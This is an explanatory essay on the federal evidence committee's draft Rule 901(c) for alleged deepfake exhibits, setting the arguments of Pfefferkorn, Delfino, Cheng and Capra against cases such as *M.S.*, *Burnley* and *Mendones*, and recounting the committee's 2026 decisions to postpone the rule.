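Pfefferkorn's strongest argument against a higher standard is about people who have genuine recordings but little money. In 2020 she imagined a lawsuit over police brutality. A bystander has filmed the incident clearly on a cheap phone. The officers' body cameras recorded only blurry, muffled footage, but they automatically attach data that helps authenticate it. The officers' lawyers call the bystander's video a deepfake. The plaintiff cannot afford an expert, and the plaintiff's lawyer fears that the bystander would be a vulnerable witness, so they withdraw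 the video.

By 2026 the technology in this example was on sale. A standard called C2PA lets a camera attach a secure record of a file's origin and later edits. Pfefferkorn told the Stanford students that cameras with this feature could cost $9,000. She worries that jurors who know about the feature will distrust ordinary phone videos, and that this will most hurt people who are already less likely to be believed. She calls this a "reverse CSI effect", after the television series that supposedly taught jurors to expect high-tech proof.

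In *Pay-to-Play*, Delfino worries about litigants who cannot afford an expert, such as a person who needs to prove that a damaging video is fake. The stricter rule she considered in 2024 would normally have made the challenger pay for an expert, but Gizmodo reported that the other party could have had to pay if the challenger lacked the money. That would help a poor defendant facing a wealthy company, but it would not help much if neither side had money. Pfefferkorn expects qualified experts to remain scarce and expensive.

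The two worries lead to different views of the rules because one concerns the person offering a recording and the other concerns the person challenging it. A higher standard makes it harder for the bystander to get a genuine video admitted. The current standard is harder on someone framed by a fake, who may have to convince a jury without an expert. Finding out whether a recording is real costs money under either standard.

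Pfefferkorn's example also shows that a low standard alone does not protect the bystander's video. Under the existing rules, the plaintiff withdraws the video because answering the accusation that it is a deepfake costs too much. Delfino's 2025 proposal would help if the officers' lawyers offered no evidence for the accusation. But if the judge accepted the officers' own testimony as enough evidence of a deepfake, the plaintiff would be worse off than under the existing rules.

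### Trusting the source instead of the recording

Cheng bases his argument for keeping the rules on how people decide what to trust. They start with a rough idea of how often a given kind of evidence is forged, which he calls a base rate. Most people accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, but they are more careful with testimony because witnesses can easily lie. Base rates change with technology. Printed letterhead was once harder to fake than handwriting, but cheap printers made it easier.

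Suppose a juror assumes that 95% of recordings are genuine, and an expert then finds an irregularity four times as common in fakes as in genuine recordings. A juror who reasons correctly will still put the chance that this recording is genuine at about 83%. A juror who assumes that only half are genuine will put it at 20% after the same testimony. On Cheng's view, jurors will move toward the more skeptical starting point as deepfakes spread, and will rely on the witness who presents a recording instead of trusting it because it is a recording.

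Cheng accepts that jurors will make mistakes in the meantime. He replies that they also overrate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot liars, and that courts usually deal with this through cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions. He acknowledges that New Jersey's highest court went further in 2011, when it required special instructions on eyewitness identification and a hearing before the judge, much as some of the deepfake proposals would.

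Capra replied in his April 2026 memo that the adjustment could take a long time and that many jurors would be fooled in the meantime. He also pointed out that a lower base rate would apply to genuine recordings and deepfakes alike. In the example above, a genuine recording with an innocent irregularity, perhaps from file compression, would also fall to 20%. The second objection is stronger because it would still apply after jurors had adjusted. Participants in the experiment reported by Legal Theory Blog too readily dismissed real videos as fake, which is some evidence that people can become too skeptical.

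Cheng himself sees a danger in relying on the source, because some jurors in a polarized society may distrust certain witnesses from the start. In Pfefferkorn's police case, jurors would then trust the clear video only as much as they trusted the bystander, whom the plaintiff's lawyer was afraid to call.

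## The committee's draft rule, tested on real cases

The Committee agreed to draft its own deepfake rule on November 8, 2024, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). By June 2025 it had a text but had decided not to publish it. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that members saw less need for public comment on deepfakes and wanted a rule they could bring in quickly if problems arose. Capra revised the text in an April 2026 memo, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discussed in May.

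### How the draft works

Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an exhibit must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the challenger does this, the judge may admit the exhibit only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. If the challenger does not, the usual sufficiency standard applies.

The draft rule comes with a Committee Note, commentary that helps courts interpret it. The note explains that once the higher standard applies, testimony from a witness who recognizes a voice or a face "will not ordinarily" show that an item is probably authentic, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

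In April Capra added a notice requirement. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the challenger must notify the other parties of the challenge before trial, early enough for them to respond. Capra decided against a fixed deadline, such as 30 days, because a party may discover signs of fabrication at any time and judges would constantly be granting exceptions.

He also added a definition of generative AI, adapted from a 2023 executive order. It describes a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. One member said in May that he could not tell what the definition was meant to cover.

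### How close it is to Delfino's proposal

The proposal Delfino (2025) sent to the Committee begins with the same threshold for the challenger and also has the judge decide by the preponderance standard. Capra credits her report with persuading the Committee to limit the rule to generative AI. He accepts that this limit may leave out some fakes, but he expects standard tools to catch those more easily.

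The main difference is that Delfino requires additional proof of reliability. If a voice witness is the prosecutor's only proof and persuades the judge that the recorded threat is 70% likely to be genuine, the judge could admit the recording under the Committee's draft but apparently not under Delfino's. The Committee Note narrows this gap by warning judges that such a witness will seldom be so persuasive, though a judge may still be persuaded.

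Neither text would stop the challenger from making the same argument to the jury. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the Committee, compared this to a confession that the defendant says the police coerced. The judge decides whether to admit the confession, and the defendant can still tell the jury that it was coerced.

In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) describe the alternative they urged the Committee to consider. Under their test, a court would weigh the value of the evidence as proof against its prejudicial effect, but only after a sufficient showing of fabrication.

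### What counts as evidence of fabrication

The draft rule's effect depends heavily on how easily a challenger can meet its threshold. Furman suggested that a criminal defendant might do it with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would have to find the statement sufficient and that a simple claim of "deepfake" would fail. But under the sufficiency standard, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe the evidence, and juries can believe a party's sworn word, so a sworn denial would probably be enough in many cases, as Furman suggested.

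Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, had the opposite worry. She asked how a challenger could produce evidence of a good deepfake if nobody can detect one. Capra replied that the device the file originated on, or its place among genuine files, might show that it was fake.

He later proposed a longer list for the Committee Note in a September memo, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. The list includes missing metadata, unexplained edits, the absence of the original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. The last of these would help the man in Capra's earlier example, whose hospital records show that he could not have been at the bank. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight items on the list concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

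Genuine recordings can have the same features. A bystander who sent a video through a messaging app and later replaced her phone may have no original file and little metadata. In Pfefferkorn's police brutality example, the officers' lawyers might then be able to invoke the higher standard without hiring an expert.

*DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 federal case from Nevada, shows how uncertain the threshold could be. A man who sued after a scuffle with casino security claimed that someone had inserted fake speech into the footage, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. The police and the casino answered with sworn statements and a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. Capra thought a clear threshold might have saved some of this effort. But the jolt is arguably an unexplained edit, so the judge might have had to hold the same inquiry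 under his September list.

### Four cases under three rules

Capra's April memo discusses four cases that test the choice of rule more directly. Three are from state courts, so the table below applies federal standards to facts that those courts judged under state law. The last three columns are estimates.

| Case | What the court did | Sufficiency standard | Draft Rule 901(c) | Delfino's 2025 proposal |
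|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Amyda* | Admitted the video | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| *Matter of M.S.* | Excluded the videos | Probably admitted | Probably admitted | Probably admitted |
| *Burnley v. Valentin* | Accepted the recording | Admitted | Probably excluded if the denial counts as evidence | Excluded if the denial counts as evidence, unless there is more proof |
| *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* | Rejected two exhibits and dismissed the case | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

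*Amyda* supports Pfefferkorn's position. The defendant argued before and throughout his trial that AI might have made a video showing him committing sexual abuse, but he offered no evidence. The Iowa appeals court wrote that "bare conjecture is not enough". Capra conceded that the court had handled the claim exactly as the draft would require. He added that the case does not settle what happens when a challenger does have evidence.

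The defendant in *Amyda* was still able to argue at trial, without support, that the video was fake. Capra suggested that the Committee Note could have helped the trial judge prevent this. But the note relies on Rule 403 and on judges' existing authority over what lawyers argue, so the judge already had the means to stop him.

In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court took a much stricter approach. A party in family court had offered videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. In February 2026 the Court of Appeals held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated them. The majority was concerned that a party who had held the videos was technically skilled. It also gave no weight to the match between the furniture in the videos and the real room, because forgers often start with genuine footage and change only what they need to.

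That is a good reason to give matching details less weight, but a weaker one to ignore them, because they still rule out a forger who had no pictures of the room. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the majority had no evidence of fabrication and was now demanding an expert to answer a baseless claim. She contrasted this with the Committee's draft, which she called "eminently logical".

*M.S.* supports Delfino's argument for a uniform threshold, because a court without one imposed a heavier burden on the proponent than she would. It also supports Pfefferkorn's warning about strict standards, because if the videos were genuine, the court lost direct evidence of child abuse. Capra told the Committee that the draft would have changed the result, but his September list makes that less certain. A challenger could argue that custody of the videos gave the skilled party an opportunity to tamper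 with them.

Another problem with requiring evidence of fabrication first is that a challenger may need the other side's device to find it, and so may never reach the second step. In *United States v. Martinez*, a federal case from California, the defendant claimed that the government's wiretap recordings were fabricated or altered and asked to inspect the original equipment to prove it. The judge refused, partly because the defendant could make his argument to the jury. Capra considered this "less than ideal", since he wants to keep unsupported claims away from jurors. But the draft rule would not have given the defendant access to the equipment either.

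*Burnley* is the most useful of the four cases for Delfino. In a federal lawsuit in Virginia over a settlement, the defendant denied being the speaker in a recorded phone call and said the recording was a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. That was enough under current law, even though a voice clone can fool such a witness.

Nobody established that the recording in *Burnley* was fake, so the case does not show that the judge made a mistake. It is also unclear whether a new rule would have changed the ruling. Capra told the Committee that the challenge was credible, but in his memo he mentioned only the defendant's denial. If the denial counted as evidence of fabrication, the proponent would have needed something beyond the voice witness, perhaps phone company records of the call. If it was a bare claim, the judge would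 have admitted the recording under any of the three rules.

*Mendones*, a California housing dispute, is the only one of the four cases in which the court found a deepfake. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in the plaintiffs' videos spoke in a monotone and that her mouth did not match her words. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required a feature found only on much newer phones. Kolakowski punished the plaintiffs by dismissing the lawsuit.

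This supports Pfefferkorn's view that judges already have effective tools. But Capra called the video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski also remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

Capra believes the draft would have helped with those exhibits. The defendants would have had to present evidence of fabrication, and the plaintiffs would then have had to prove that the exhibits were genuine. A burden of proof helps a judge who cannot tell whether an exhibit is genuine, because the proponent loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, but it does not give the court money or expertise. The draft also applies only when a party challenges an exhibit, so a judge could not invoke it on suspicion alone.

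In *M.S.*, *Burnley* and *Mendones*, judges decided whether the recordings were acceptable, so the cases are little help in testing Delfino's claim that jurors handle deepfakes worse than judges do.

### Capra's case for publishing the draft

Capra had written in earlier memos that a deepfake rule would have little use. In April 2026 he wrote that this had changed, because the issue had reached several federal courts and New York's highest court. He thought *M.S.* raised doubts about how well courts could handle sweeping claims of fabrication on their own.

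Capra's more important reason was that the current standard of proof is too low. If an opponent offers credible evidence that a video is a deepfake, the proponent can respond with a witness who recognizes the people in it, and the judge must then leave the question to the jury. Capra also argued that judges would become better than jurors at identifying fakes because they are "repeat players".

The point about the standard follows from the text of Rule 901. The point about experience is weaker for now, because very few judges in the federal survey had seen a deepfake challenge. Judges would get more practice if deepfakes became as common as Capra expects.

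He also argued that waiting was risky because rulemaking is slow. Even if the Committee had approved the draft for comment in May 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028. The Committee could use the comment period to see whether deepfakes were causing problems and withdraw the rule if they were not. It had published Rule 707, its proposal on openly acknowledged AI output, on the same understanding. Five of the comments on that proposal also asked for a deepfake rule, including one from the Innocence Project, which warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

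### The decision to wait

The Committee did not follow Capra's advice when it met on May 7. The minutes attached to the report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules record a long disagreement. Shapiro said that the Justice Department considered the existing rules adequate. She feared that a special rule would delay trials, force the government to hire experts routinely, and encourage parties to allege deepfakes. She also doubted that judges would do better than jurors with fakes so hard to detect.

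The federal public defender on the Committee wanted to publish the draft and saw no harm in inviting comments. The split fits each side's interests, since prosecutors offer many of the recordings in criminal trials and would have to meet the higher standard. But one member pointed out that the rule could also protect prosecutors. If a defendant offered a fake video to discredit a cooperating witness, the government could demand more proof that the video was authentic than it can now.

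Other members disagreed about whether deepfakes are really different from older forgeries. One said that judges had long experience with forgeries and that offering a fake is already a crime. Furman replied that AI fakes are very easy to make, hard to detect and unusually powerful when jurors can see or hear them. He asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because a broader rule would disturb settled law on matters such as social media posts.

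One member also objected to publishing a draft just to gather information, saying that the Committee traditionally publishes a text when it is ready to propose it and that the public might misunderstand. Furman then suggested holding a small conference with technical experts and trial lawyers at the fall meeting. Nobody objected, so the Committee never voted on publication. The postponement moved the earliest possible effective date back a year, to December 2029.

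### The October meeting

Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents companies and defense lawyers, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the fall conference was supposed to consider whether the two AI rules were needed and, if so, how to make them workable. The Committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026.

Brinsa, a business consultant, describes what two of the panelists said. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She said that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check where content came from. She also said that watermarks will improve but will not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns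 Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also reported that the two companies had warned of difficulties for the courts.

Anderson's view is a prediction, and the panel also included independent specialists such as Hany Farid of Dartmouth. If she is right, that strengthens Delfino's claim that jurors and witnesses cannot recognize a good fake, but also Shapiro's objection, because judges could not recognize one either. Judges applying the draft rule would then have to rely almost entirely on outside evidence, such as the original device and the record of who had held the file. Police departments and large companies usually keep better records of this kind than a person with a phone.

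Five days after the meeting, Brinsa wrote that the Committee had still not approved the draft. According to Law360, officials were moving that fall toward shelving the wider AI rules project, which had stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Shelving the project might change little in practice for draft Rule 901(c), because in May the Committee had already planned to finish the text and hold it "in abeyance" until it concluded that courts needed it.
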